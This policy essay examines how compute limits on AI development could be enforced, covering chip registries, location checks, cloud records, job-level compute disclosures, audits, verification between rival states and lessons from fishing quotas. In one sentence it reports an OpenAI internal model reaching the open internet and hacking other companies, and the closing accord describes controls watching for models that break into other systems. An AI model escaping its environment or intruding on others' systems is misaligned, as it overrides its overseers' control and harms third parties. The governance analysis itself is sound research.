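Nvidia argues that selling more chips in China benefits the United States and that limits on remote access would backfire. The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who can't get American chips will switch to Chinese ones, giving Nvidia's competitors the customers and income they need to improve. The Trump administration partly accepted this argument in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said then that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Nvidia has money at stake, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. It is strongest for chips that Chinese manufacturers could soon match and weakest for Nvidia's newest ones.

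Supporters of strict controls think computing power is what China most lacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the remote-access rule because it would protect America's AI lead (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The licensing records give this view some support. Applications for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese companies expected to need far more compute than they could get at home, and few of them would rent chips in Malaysia if they could easily buy enough.

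The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training advanced models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Neither claim is proof, and even if both are true, the controls could still be raising costs and causing delays. To estimate the length of any delays, researchers would need to know how much compute Chinese companies use, including smuggled and rented chips that are missing from official counts.

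## Counting compute and auditing its use

An inspector who enforces a limit on compute has to find out how many chips a company has and where they are, how much computation the chips did, and what the computation was for. Each is harder to establish than the one before.

Meta, for example, has announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, that many chips can perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 20 hours. An inspector who counted them would learn that Meta could train a model at that threshold within a day, but not whether it had done so.

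### Finding the chips

Sales records are the obvious place to start counting compute, because few companies make advanced chips. American exporters already have to tell the government who is buying controlled chips and how many. These records go out of date when a buyer resells or moves the chips.

A chip registry would follow each chip after its first sale, as a land registry does for a house. Owners would report every chip they bought, sold or scrapped, and an official could check the result with simple arithmetic:

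chips now = chips at the last count + bought − sold − scrapped

If a company had 100,000 chips last year, bought 20,000, sold 5,000 and scrapped 1,000, it should have 114,000. If inspectors find only 110,000, the company has to explain what happened to the other 4,000. Each reported sale should also match another company's reported purchase, much as New Zealand checks fishermen's reports against those of fish buyers.

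Chip registries are still only a proposal. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests a simpler step, mapping the large clusters with their sizes and owners. Officials could start with what companies announce, then require chip sellers to disclose large sales and owners to report large clusters. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, required American companies to report any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers.

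Satellite images and energy data could reveal unreported clusters. Erben and colleagues would use them only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud. They think mapping the clusters is feasible because few companies have enough chips to train a model above the threshold. But only a minority of the clusters and chip sellers are in the EU, so the Commission would depend on other governments for most of the information.

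A location check could confirm that a chip is where the records put it. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

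A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could explain it. The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. The Chip Security bill, introduced in Congress in 2025, would make location checks compulsory for export-controlled chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still asking for the bill in late 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

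### Measuring what the chips did

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the compute, training time and energy it used, and the Commission can ask to see the documents. Erben and colleagues explain how officials could check these figures without visiting a data centre.

They could compare two estimates from the developer, one based on its hardware and one based on the size of the model and its training data. For the imaginary company in the section on thresholds, these came to 9.6 × 10²⁴ and 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close agreement. Officials could then make a third estimate from the electricity. An H100 in a large cluster needs about 1.25 kilowatts before cooling, so the company's 10,000 chips would use about 8,400 megawatt-hours in 28 days. An official who knew only the electricity figure could work backwards:

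8,400 MWh ÷ 1.25 kW ≈ 6.7 million chip-hours

6.7 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the chips had used twice as much electricity, the official would have good reason to ask what else they had been doing.

Such comparisons catch only large discrepancies. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, because honest estimates made by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. This precision is enough for a threshold but not for a quota. The developer also supplies all the figures, so the comparison can reveal mistakes but not figures that were falsified consistently.

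Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, because they have to send bills and keep the machines running. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them for several weeks is probably training a large model. The same records give a ceiling on the size of the run. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days:

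20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the developer declares a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it has accounted for less than a quarter of what the chips could do. It may have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers, and data on traffic between chips would help check that explanation.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that the developer's chips ran at 40% of their peak. If they ran at 20%, it would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 60% it would be 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that identical chips can do very different amounts of work, depending on their software and how they are connected. Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, for instance, uses one kind of chip to process the prompt and another to generate the reply. A regulator therefore needs to know how a cluster is set up as well as how many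 chips are in it.

Cloud records are less useful when the cloud company and the developer are closely linked or are the same company, as at Google. The EU also has limited reach, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. An honest developer would lose little, and officials could spend more time on those who refused.

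All this helps to check training that a developer has declared. To find undeclared training, Erben and colleagues would have cloud companies identify any customer that rents more than a set amount of compute, and find out who owns the customer and what it wants the chips for. Banks already make similar checks on their customers to prevent money laundering. Biden's order included a basic version for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

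Officials could also check a developer's reported compute against the model's test scores. Models trained with more compute generally do better, so a surprisingly good score from a model that reportedly took little compute would be a reason to ask the developer about it. The score wouldn't prove that the report was false, since better algorithms and distillation raise scores too.

An employee who knows about an unreported training run could settle the matter much faster. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities consider whether this is enough for staff at AI and cloud companies, who may need a secure way to report anonymously.

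### Logging each job

Enforcing a cap on capabilities R&D requires knowing both how much compute a company used and what it was used for. An auditor might know exactly how many FLOP a company performed but not whether 20% or 60% of them went toward making its models more capable. Verified compute allocation disclosures (VCADs) are meant to solve this problem.

They would be useful for other limits too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers a rule that would let companies use only older models for their own research. The rule doesn't limit compute, but to enforce it, an auditor would have to know which models were running on all the company's chips. Lifland also argues that auditors need to see small experiments as well as large training runs. If researchers keep improving their algorithms while a run waits for approval, the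 improvements accumulate, and the model may become suddenly more capable once the run begins.

Larsen and Dean would start with a database of every job that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records who started the job, the type of chip, the period and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of job:

- For research, the company records the code and data, any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, and the agent that started it, if there was one.
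- For customers' requests, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will later feed into training. It also keeps the text itself, unless the customer has a contract that forbids this.
- For its own staff's use of models, it records much the same, with a link to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- For monitoring, such as a program that looks for misuse, it records which jobs the program is watching.

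The links between jobs matter because AI agents can now start experiments themselves. Without those links, an auditor might find thousands of small jobs and not be able to tell that they belonged to one project.

### Converting and classifying

The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit. In the table, which uses six sample entries from Larsen and Dean's website, a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100s, a TPU v7 as 2.3 and a Trainium2 as 0.7.

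| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script with a web dataset | GB200 | 96,000 | 240,000 |
| Customer's request, large model | TPU v7 | 310 | 713 |
| Customer's request, small model | Trainium2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Internal use of a preview model | H100 | 45 | 45 |
| Check for misuse | H100 | 8 | 8 |
| Evaluation script with reinforcement-learning environments | GB200 | 12,400 | 31,000 |

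The choice of conversion rates can change the measured share of compute that goes to research. A company might do its research on a million new chips and serve customers with a million H100s. If each new chip counts as 2.3 H100s, research takes up 70% of the company's compute. If the new chips do three times as much work as H100s in practice, and the company counts them that way, the share rises to 75%, although nothing about the company has changed. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that each company publish its conversion rates.

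Next, the company uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities R&D mainly covers running experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using models internally to help with any of these.

The last job in the table, which tests a model in the kind of environments developers use for training, is hard to classify. It looks like safety work if the researchers only want to know whether the model would help with a cyberattack, but it is capabilities R&D if they use the scores to decide how to train the next model. The six jobs total about 272,000 H100-equivalent hours, and the training script accounts for 88% of them. Counting the evaluation as capabilities R&D too raises the capabilities share to almost 100%.

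An internal coding assistant is another borderline case. In one afternoon, an engineer may use it to fix the company's billing page, which has no real effect on AI capabilities, and to speed up the training code, which does. The company's log would link the assistant to any research jobs it launched, but someone would still have to decide how much of its remaining use to count as research.

Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary isn't very important, provided that a company can't get large capability gains from compute outside the capabilities category. This favours a broad definition, which would count some safety research as capabilities work. The Institute for Progress takes a narrower approach, which would name the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Auditors would have fewer activities to look for, but somebody would have to update the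 list as research methods changed.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, machines under repair and new ones not yet in use. The idle share is 7% in Larsen and Dean's example, which would be 70,000 chips for a company with a million H100-equivalents, so an auditor would want evidence that they were idle.

### Publishing the results

Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a disclosure every two weeks. It would give the overall division of compute, the method the company and auditor used to work it out, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities R&D. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

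This sample is more powerful than it looks. Suppose the company has put a share *f* of this compute in the wrong category. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one misclassified project appears among the 30 is:

1 − (1 − f)³⁰

| Misclassified share of the compute sampled | Chance that one disclosure includes an example | Chance over six disclosures, about three months |
|---|---|---|
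| 2% | 45% | 97% |
| 5% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Readers still have to recognise a misclassified project from its description. If they noticed only half of these projects, a company with 10% in the wrong category would have a 79% chance of being found out in a given fortnight, instead of 96%.

Companies also have to face consequences for false reports. As a first step, Larsen and Dean would include the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish. Later, they would move the disclosures to financial reports or have a regulator require them directly, with penalties large enough to deter false reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then order their own internal checks to make sure that what they signed was true.

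Financial accounts already contain a crude version of this information. Public companies generally report the cost of serving customers separately from research and development. But accounts measure dollars, so a company that negotiates a lower rent for its chips appears to use less compute. The research figure also includes salaries, and it doesn't separate work on capabilities from work on safety.

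### How accurate an audit has to be

Lifland explains that an auditor has to establish that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company says, and that the company has no other compute. Hidden or misclassified compute is the main threat to the system.

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive them.

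How far a company could exceed a cap depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported capabilities share, a company that reports 20% uses at most 21.2%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the true share could be 26%, which is 30% above a 20% cap. The table shows the second case for three caps. The last column shows how long a company whose compute triples every year would take to grow by the same amount.

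| Cap on capabilities share | Highest true share | Excess over the cap | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 3 months |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 4 months |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 9 months |

A regulator could allow for the error by setting the limit on reported shares below the cap. To be sure that a company's true share was no more than 20%, it would accept reports of up to 14%. This doesn't work for a 5% cap, because even a company that reported zero might be using 6%. An audit with this margin of error could support a moderate slowdown, but a nearly complete halt to capabilities R&D would need either a better audit or a simpler rule.

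Lifland and colleagues propose a temporary rule requiring a company to use all its compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would then not need to classify research, but they would still have to check that the customers were genuine and that the company was not storing up data to train on later.

### Who would do it

No profession of compute auditors exists yet. The nearest thing is the embedded evaluator, which Amodei proposed in September 2026. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, he wanted AI companies to give outside organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) the same continuing access to internal systems and training processes that employees have. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

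Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but reports that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them access to everything an employee would see. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and arranging the access is expensive and annoying.

Auditors could manage the work if they relied mostly on samples. Sampling thirty projects every two weeks would mean 780 a year for each company. If a specialist needed a day to investigate each project, auditing five companies would take about 18 specialists, nearly half the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Searching for compute that a company had left out of its log would take more staff with different skills.

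Lifland and colleagues would prefer auditors from the government or an independent body, with the same access as a privileged employee. They think that staff interviews and strong whistleblower protection might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. This approach would be much cheaper and could start sooner, but its success depends on how many employees would know about a violation and be prepared to report it.

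Mowshowitz doubts that outside audits will have much force unless the law says what happens when a company fails one. He thinks any company could write a risk report that satisfied the letter of the law. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company may submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Companies could treat compute reports under SB 53 the same way, though a number is harder to fudge than a description of risk if an auditor can trace it to the log.

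Companies in the United States also have to consider antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down as a restriction on output or innovation by competitors. An existing law that protects joint research would protect them only partly. A company that only publishes its own audited figures should be at less risk, because it hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. Holland & Knight concludes that companies planning to pace their work together should involve the government and may need an exemption from Congress.

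The most serious objection to these audits is that they could leak confidential information. The logs would contain research code, descriptions of unreleased models and some customers' conversations. An auditor who worked at several companies would know things about each that the others would pay a great deal to learn, and a spy could learn all of it by hacking that one auditor.

One reply is that the auditor could inspect the records on the company's premises, remove nothing, and publish only percentages and short project descriptions. Some questions don't even require seeing the code. Erben and colleagues note that a cloud company can potentially verify how much compute a customer used without access to proprietary information. This reply works fairly well for measuring quantities but less well for classification, because someone has to know what an experiment was to decide whether it makes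 a model more capable.

### When the other side is a rival state

American regulators might accept a report from an auditor hired by Anthropic, but China would not, and the United States would not accept one from an auditor working for a Chinese company. If two rival states agreed on a cap, each would want evidence the other could not fake, and neither would want the other's inspectors to copy its best models.

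*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts to study this problem for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A state would have to check that declared models were trained as claimed and have the required properties, such as having passed a safety test. It would also have to check that the other side had accounted for all the work in its known data centres and had no hidden ones.

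Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle be enough to verify compliance, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. The table adds the methods from earlier in this section.

| Method | What it would show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export and sales records | Who first received the chips | In use |
| Chip registry or cluster map | Who has the chips now | Proposed |
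| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Prototyped |
| Cloud companies' records | The most compute a customer could have used | In use for billing, proposed as evidence for regulators |
| VCAD | What a company's compute was used for | Proposed |
| Embedded evaluators | What goes on inside a company | In use, with limited access |
| Layer 1: security features in chips | A trustworthy log of each chip's activity | Some in use for cybersecurity, proposed for verification |
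| Layer 2: network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Proposed |
| Layer 3: power meters and other sensors | Whether declared jobs add up to all the work done | Proposed |
| Layer 4: whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | In use in the EU, proposed for international agreements |
| Layer 5: interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Used in other fields, proposed for AI agreements |
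| Layer 6: national intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Used in other fields, proposed for AI agreements |

The methods that rely on people need the least preparation, but nobody can say how well they would work, since a government might staff a secret project only with its most loyal people. Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but a state would first have to trust chips that its rival, or its rival's supplier, might have tampered with. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

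One advantage of the external devices is that engineers could attach some of them to existing chips. Suppose the power meters in a data centre imply that its chips did 100 units of work in a month, but its owner has declared jobs that add up to only 97. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs on a computer they trust, to check that the jobs produce the claimed results and take the claimed amount of work. They would then have three units left to explain. Nobody yet knows how to estimate precisely how much electricity a given AI job should use, and until engineers solve that problem, inspectors couldn't conclude much from such a small gap.

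### A design that trusts nobody's chips

Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, has drafted a more specific design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes the worst case, in which each government works together with all its companies to break the agreement or to steal the other side's secrets. It works roughly like this:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data that passes between the chips.
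2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing anything in the record changes the hash, but nobody can practically reconstruct the record from it.
3. The inspecting country receives only the hashes. The owner of the data centre keeps the records.
4. Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching records into an isolated set of computers on its own site.
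5. These computers check that the records match the hashes, and rerun the jobs to see whether they explain the recorded traffic. They then release an answer in a form that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether the job broke a rule.

The owner can't rewrite its history, because it has already handed over the fingerprints. The confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. This answers the confidentiality objection better than an auditor's promise would.

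Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can have its own processors calculate the same hashes and compare the results. A mismatch would reveal a faulty or compromised device. But guards, cameras and inspectors would have to watch the equipment continuously, checking who enters the data centre, what those people touch and whether the cables are still in the right place. Cankaya would let the owner insist on inspection teams from diverse backgrounds, whose members would watch one another.

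Random checks work well here for the same reason that observers can deter a fisherman who has to make many illegal trips. Suppose inspectors check one job in 10,000, and a forbidden project involves 50,000 jobs. If they recognise any forbidden job that they check, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Cankaya weighs the chance of detection against the penalty, as with fishing fines. For a state, the penalty might be that the agreement ends and the race to build more powerful AI resumes.

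False alarms could undermine the system. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened three million and wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would have three false alarms every day. A failed match might mean a secret project, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in a chip's memory. If inspectors treated every alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they got used to dismissing alarms, a cheater could blame a violation on a malfunction. The two sides would need to test the system beforehand to learn which errors are normal. They would also need to agree on how an investigation proceeds and when it ends.

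Cankaya also questions whether totals and percentages are enough between rivals. Knowing how many FLOP a country used for training, or how it divided its compute between training and inference, wouldn't show whether it was running a forbidden model. The design therefore records every job separately. Cankaya's criticism of relying on a VCAD is fair for an agreement about particular models or uses. For an agreement that only capped a country's research compute, totals would be enough, although inspectors would still have to look at individual jobs to check them.

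The design uses components that suppliers already sell, at least in principle, because Cankaya wants it to be installable within weeks or months. The equipment should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with 100,000 chips at US$25,000 each, 1% would be US$25 million. The system is still a working draft, which Cankaya published so that engineers, security experts and diplomats could find its mistakes before anyone tried to build it.

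## Whether compute limits can work without local institutions

The Netherlands, Iceland and New Zealand took between 6 and 23 years from their first catch limits to the last major repairs of their fishing quota systems. If AI compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow about 4,000-fold in six years. A government that wanted to cap it could hardly spend that long creating the registry, inspectors, measurement rules, courts and accepted procedures locally. It would have to do much of this in months, borrow it from another country or manage without it.

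### The case for managing without them

Supporters of quick limits point to the small number of chip factories. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them with factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax. The United States requires those factories, and the pharmacies they supply, to register and accept inspections, and most other people are hardly affected. The article argues that chip factories would be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they have bigger owners. However, the American drug rules rely on existing inspectors, databases and courts. The comparison suggests that the burden of chip rules would be tolerable, but it doesn't show that a country could enforce them without such institutions.

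There are also few developers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model now costs. A regulator would have far fewer parties to deal with than New Zealand did when it had to assess 2,400 people before handing out inshore fishing quotas. The companies' data centres are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference among what inspectors could verify now or soon.

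Governments can also attach conditions to the sale of a chip, before it reaches a country with no inspectors. The American licences of January 2026 for sales to China already do this. A rule on new sales doesn't cover the chips people already own, but these soon become a small part of the total. If the world's stock quadruples every year, the rule will cover three-quarters of it after one year and 94% after two.

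A developer who couldn't buy AI chips would have few alternatives. According to the same article on chip regulation, the largest successful training run spread over separate sites was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Lifland and colleagues claim that the American government could order a slowdown with almost no preparation. This is most plausible for their simplest option, the temporary order to use all compute for outside customers. They think the government could enforce this order in several ways because the rule is relatively simple. An auditor would only have to confirm that nobody was training a model.

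*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests checking limits on training with simple devices on the cables of each server rack, which holds the equivalent of about 100 H100s. In late 2025 Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, or 30,000 racks, and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. That is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes of text, per rack per second. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore leave room for customers' questions, while chips that train a large model together exchange data hundreds of thousands of times faster. A single rack training on its own would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. The devices would be cheap, but somebody would still have to enter the data centre to install and guard them.

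In June 2026 the American government shut down an AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, over a weekend because of worries about cybersecurity. Leicht (2026) explains in *The Moonshot* that officials used export controls, a foreign trade tool, because these were the strongest power available to them so quickly. They let Anthropic release the model again after it promised more safeguards. The shutdown didn't require a new agency, but anyone with an internet connection could see whether Anthropic had obeyed, whereas outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped a training run.

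### What people outside the building cannot do

A count of a company's chips reveals little about how the company uses them. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* of what a company might have to prove, such as that certain chips do only inference or that the model helping its researchers has passed particular safety tests. Sales records and satellite images can't confirm either claim.

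Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of rapid growth in inference depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of their own training programmes. These uses can be hard to tell apart. A company ordered to use inference only for customers could have its model solve a million programming problems for a friendly client, then train on the answers once the order ended. To notice this, an auditor would have to look at the client, the contract and some of the text, and know enough about AI research to see why the answers were valuable.

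Auditors also need a legal right of access that companies can't withdraw. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could restrict it as soon as an audit threatened its training. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right to arrive unannounced. Without such a right, auditors depend on what companies choose to disclose. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to report that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

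Even companies that want to comply need to know what the rules mean. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. In August 2026 the White House met the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about its rules for leading models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers. A limit also has little effect when the people who fill in the records don't accept it, as Dutch fishermen, buyers and local officials showed in the 1980s.

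### Two claims about preparation

The Institute for Progress appears to contradict Lifland and colleagues. Its researchers, Fist and colleagues, write that their preferred way of slowing AI will be impossible to implement unless the government prepares now. But the two groups are mostly describing different limits:

| Limit | Proposed by | What an auditor has to find out | What has to exist first |
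|---|---|---|---|
| All compute for outside customers | Lifland and colleagues | Whether any training is going on | A legal order and access to data centres |
| At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Lifland and colleagues | Whether the customers are genuine and the research is public | Auditors inside each company, and a way to measure capabilities |
| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Which model each internal job uses, and when its training ended | Job logs and a definition of finished training |
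| A maximum risk, such as a 1% chance a month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe | Lifland and colleagues | How dangerous each company's models and methods are | Many trained risk assessors |
| Fewer resources for automated research above a danger threshold | Fist and colleagues | Which research is automated, and whether it has crossed the threshold | Agreed thresholds and a much larger federal testing centre |

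The two groups agree about the simplest limit. Fist and colleagues write that domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, if the government relies on the threat of legal action. Lifland and colleagues admit that a limit on risk would take longer to prepare and could go badly wrong under an incompetent or malicious government.

Two groups disagree about whether compute limits should start before the institutions exist. Fist and colleagues think that managing the pace of AI requires a public authority trusted by industry, both political parties, other governments and the public, and that the United States lacks one. They want Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, at least US$84 million a year, about eight times its present budget. Lifland and colleagues would start with a crude order and develop better rules while it was in force.

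Fist and colleagues have reason to dislike that sequence, because they want AI research to continue until it passes a specific danger threshold. They warn that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a year or two may accept a pause. But a government that ordered one would have to build its more precise system while companies lost money every week and lobbied to resume training.

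### Whether the law allows it

No American law explicitly lets an official tell a company how to divide its compute. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog reviewed the statutes a president might use. An emergency law on foreign economic threats looks weaker since the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that it does not authorise tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production, but Congress wrote it to increase output rather than restrict it. The reader estimated that passing a new law and then writing detailed regulations would take four to six years.

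Other readers replied that Congress can pass a law within days in an emergency, and that the government had already stopped companies from releasing models without any specific law. These are blog comments rather than legal opinions, but history partly supports both sides. In January 2024, the government quickly used an old law, the Defense Production Act, to collect information from AI developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finished it.

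The new Congress could settle the question. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all of them supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump opposes binding limits, so Wiblin expects early progress to come from measures both parties already support, such as protecting whistleblowers and restricting chip exports.

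A legal power may achieve little if nobody has the capacity to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate new models, but would let companies release them if CAISI missed a deadline. For example, if CAISI could finish eight evaluations a year and companies released twelve models, four would be released without being evaluated.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would therefore build up the government's expertise first and regulate later if necessary. *The scramble* predicts that governments won't have that much time, because a sudden crisis will force the president to make decisions with whatever people and tools are available. If that is right, preparation is more valuable than it would be in a slow process, because officials won't be able to catch up afterwards.

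### How compute differs from fish

Fisheries show which institutions a quantity limit has needed, but some of the administrator's jobs are easier with compute than with fish, and others are much harder.

| | Fishing | Compute | Effect on a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | About 800 commercial boats in New Zealand | Five companies able to pay for a leading model | Helps |
| Visibility | Catch at sea is hard to see, landings are easy to weigh | Chips are easy to find, their work is hard to see | Helps to limit chips, hurts efforts to limit their use |
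| Substitutes | Other species, often with limits of their own | Few for AI chips, several for training compute | Helps at first, then hurts |
| Speed of change | Stocks usually change over years | World AI computing capacity up about 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 | Hurts |
| Setting the total | Scientists can survey the stock | Nobody can measure a safe amount | Hurts |
| Gain from cheating | The value of the hidden catch | Possibly a lead over every rival | Hurts |

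The small number of companies makes them easy to watch but gives each one more power over the regulator. New Zealand could take away a fisherman's permit without harming the national economy. A government would hesitate much longer before closing one of the five largest AI developers, particularly if hospitals and its own army used the company's models.

Both fishing quotas and compute caps leave room for substitutes. A skipper who runs out of snapper quota can fish for something else, and a developer who reaches a cap on training compute can improve its algorithms, learn from another company's model or use more compute for inference. New Zealand added more species to its quota system over time. A compute regulator could likewise extend its limit to inference, but it couldn't measure an improvement in algorithms as directly as officials can weigh fish.

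Setting the total may be the hardest part. Fisheries scientists can survey a stock, recommend a catch and see some years later whether the fish have recovered. They often make mistakes, as they did with orange roughy, but they know what they are trying to measure. Compute tracks a model's capabilities, but with "occasional surprising leaps", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It is an even poorer guide to how much harm the model will do. A regulator that adjusted the cap to test scores would still have to decide what score was dangerous, perhaps without having seen a dangerous model. If it set that score too high, lowering the cap the following year might be too late.

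An AI company could also gain much more from cheating than a fisherman could. A New Zealand fisherman who hides 10 tonnes of snapper saves about NZ$34,100. If an AI company could make US$10 billion by using hidden research to get ahead of its rivals, a fine would have to exceed US$11 billion to deter it, even with a 90% chance of being caught. The maximum fine under SB 53 is US$1 million per violation. A regulator could instead remove the gain by making the company delete the model or stop using it.

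Fishermen who obey a catch limit also benefit individually, since a larger stock makes fish cheaper to catch. A developer who obeys a compute cap shares the benefit of a safer world with everybody, including rivals who cheat. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests one private benefit. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a company that worked more steadily might lose less time than it expected. That could encourage a modest slowdown, but a company that thought it could win the race would probably need a stronger incentive.

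### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It doesn't limit compute, but it is a good example of what companies will promise when nobody can make them keep the promise. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

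- Internal controls watch for dangerous capabilities and for models that break into other computer systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An external auditor checks them independently.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the work and receives the reports.

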